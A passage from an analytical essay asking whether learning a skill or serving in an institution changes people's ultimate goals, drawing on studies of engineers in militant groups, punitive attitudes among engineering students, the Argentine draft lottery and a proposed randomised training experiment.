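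An interviewer for Good Authority asked Gambetta and Hertog whether militant groups recruit engineers for their technical skills or engineers bring in their friends. Recruitment for skill would not easily explain why violent left-wing groups, which also need weapons, have almost no engineers. Their 2016 book, *Engineers of jihad*, reports that social scientists and humanities students are prominent in those groups instead. Friendship could explain more, because one early recruit might bring in several classmates, but it would be a coincidence if this had happened mostly with engineers in so many separate groups. The 44 percent figure could also be too high if reporters mention a militant's degree more often when it is in engineering.

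Even if the shared cast of mind is real, it supports the co-formation view only if engineering courses produce it. Bardi and colleagues describe one study that suggests they might. Guimond (1999) found that engineering students started with much the same attitudes to criminals as arts and social science students, but became more punitive during their degrees. However, holding more punitive views is very different from being willing to kill for a cause. The Belgian graduates who began in realistic jobs, the type that includes technical work, became more agreeable than the others, which we would hardly expect if such work encouraged extremism.

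The risk for any individual engineer is also tiny. Suppose one in every 100,000 graduates in other subjects joined a violent group. Four in 100,000 engineers would then join, and the other 99,996 would have had the same kind of training without adopting such a group's goal. An engineering degree might make a few people more receptive to a movement, but they would still have to get the cause from the movement.

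### How deep the influence goes

The size of the influence seems to depend on what researchers measure. They found no average shift in the guiding values of police recruits or students toward values that fitted their training. Jobs and military service had small effects on personality in some studies, mostly around a fifth of a standard deviation or less. Conscription had its largest effects on political beliefs, which are not necessarily terminal goals. A man who comes to accept coups may still want order and safety as before, and have changed his mind only about how to get them.

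National attachment is a better candidate for a terminal goal, since people can love their country for its own sake. The Argentine draft lottery is therefore the best evidence here that a year in an institution can change what someone ultimately wants. But the change of 0.23 standard deviations was in how much people cared about something most of them already valued, and the army taught patriotism directly.

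Preferences about work are probably easier to change than broader goals. People often discover what they enjoy by doing it, and a trainee can come to prefer surgery to general practice while wanting the same things from life. That would fit MacIntyre's description of how people learn to value a practice, but it wouldn't show that the practice had changed their other goals.

Researchers could test whether learning a skill changes people's values by randomly assigning them to learn the same skill in institutions with different aims. Trainee mechanics, for example, could learn to repair trucks in an army or at a charity. If both groups' values moved in the same direction relative to those of people who had trained in neither place, learning the skill would be a plausible cause. If the army's trainees became more patriotic and the charity's more generous, the change would have come from the people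 who taught them.
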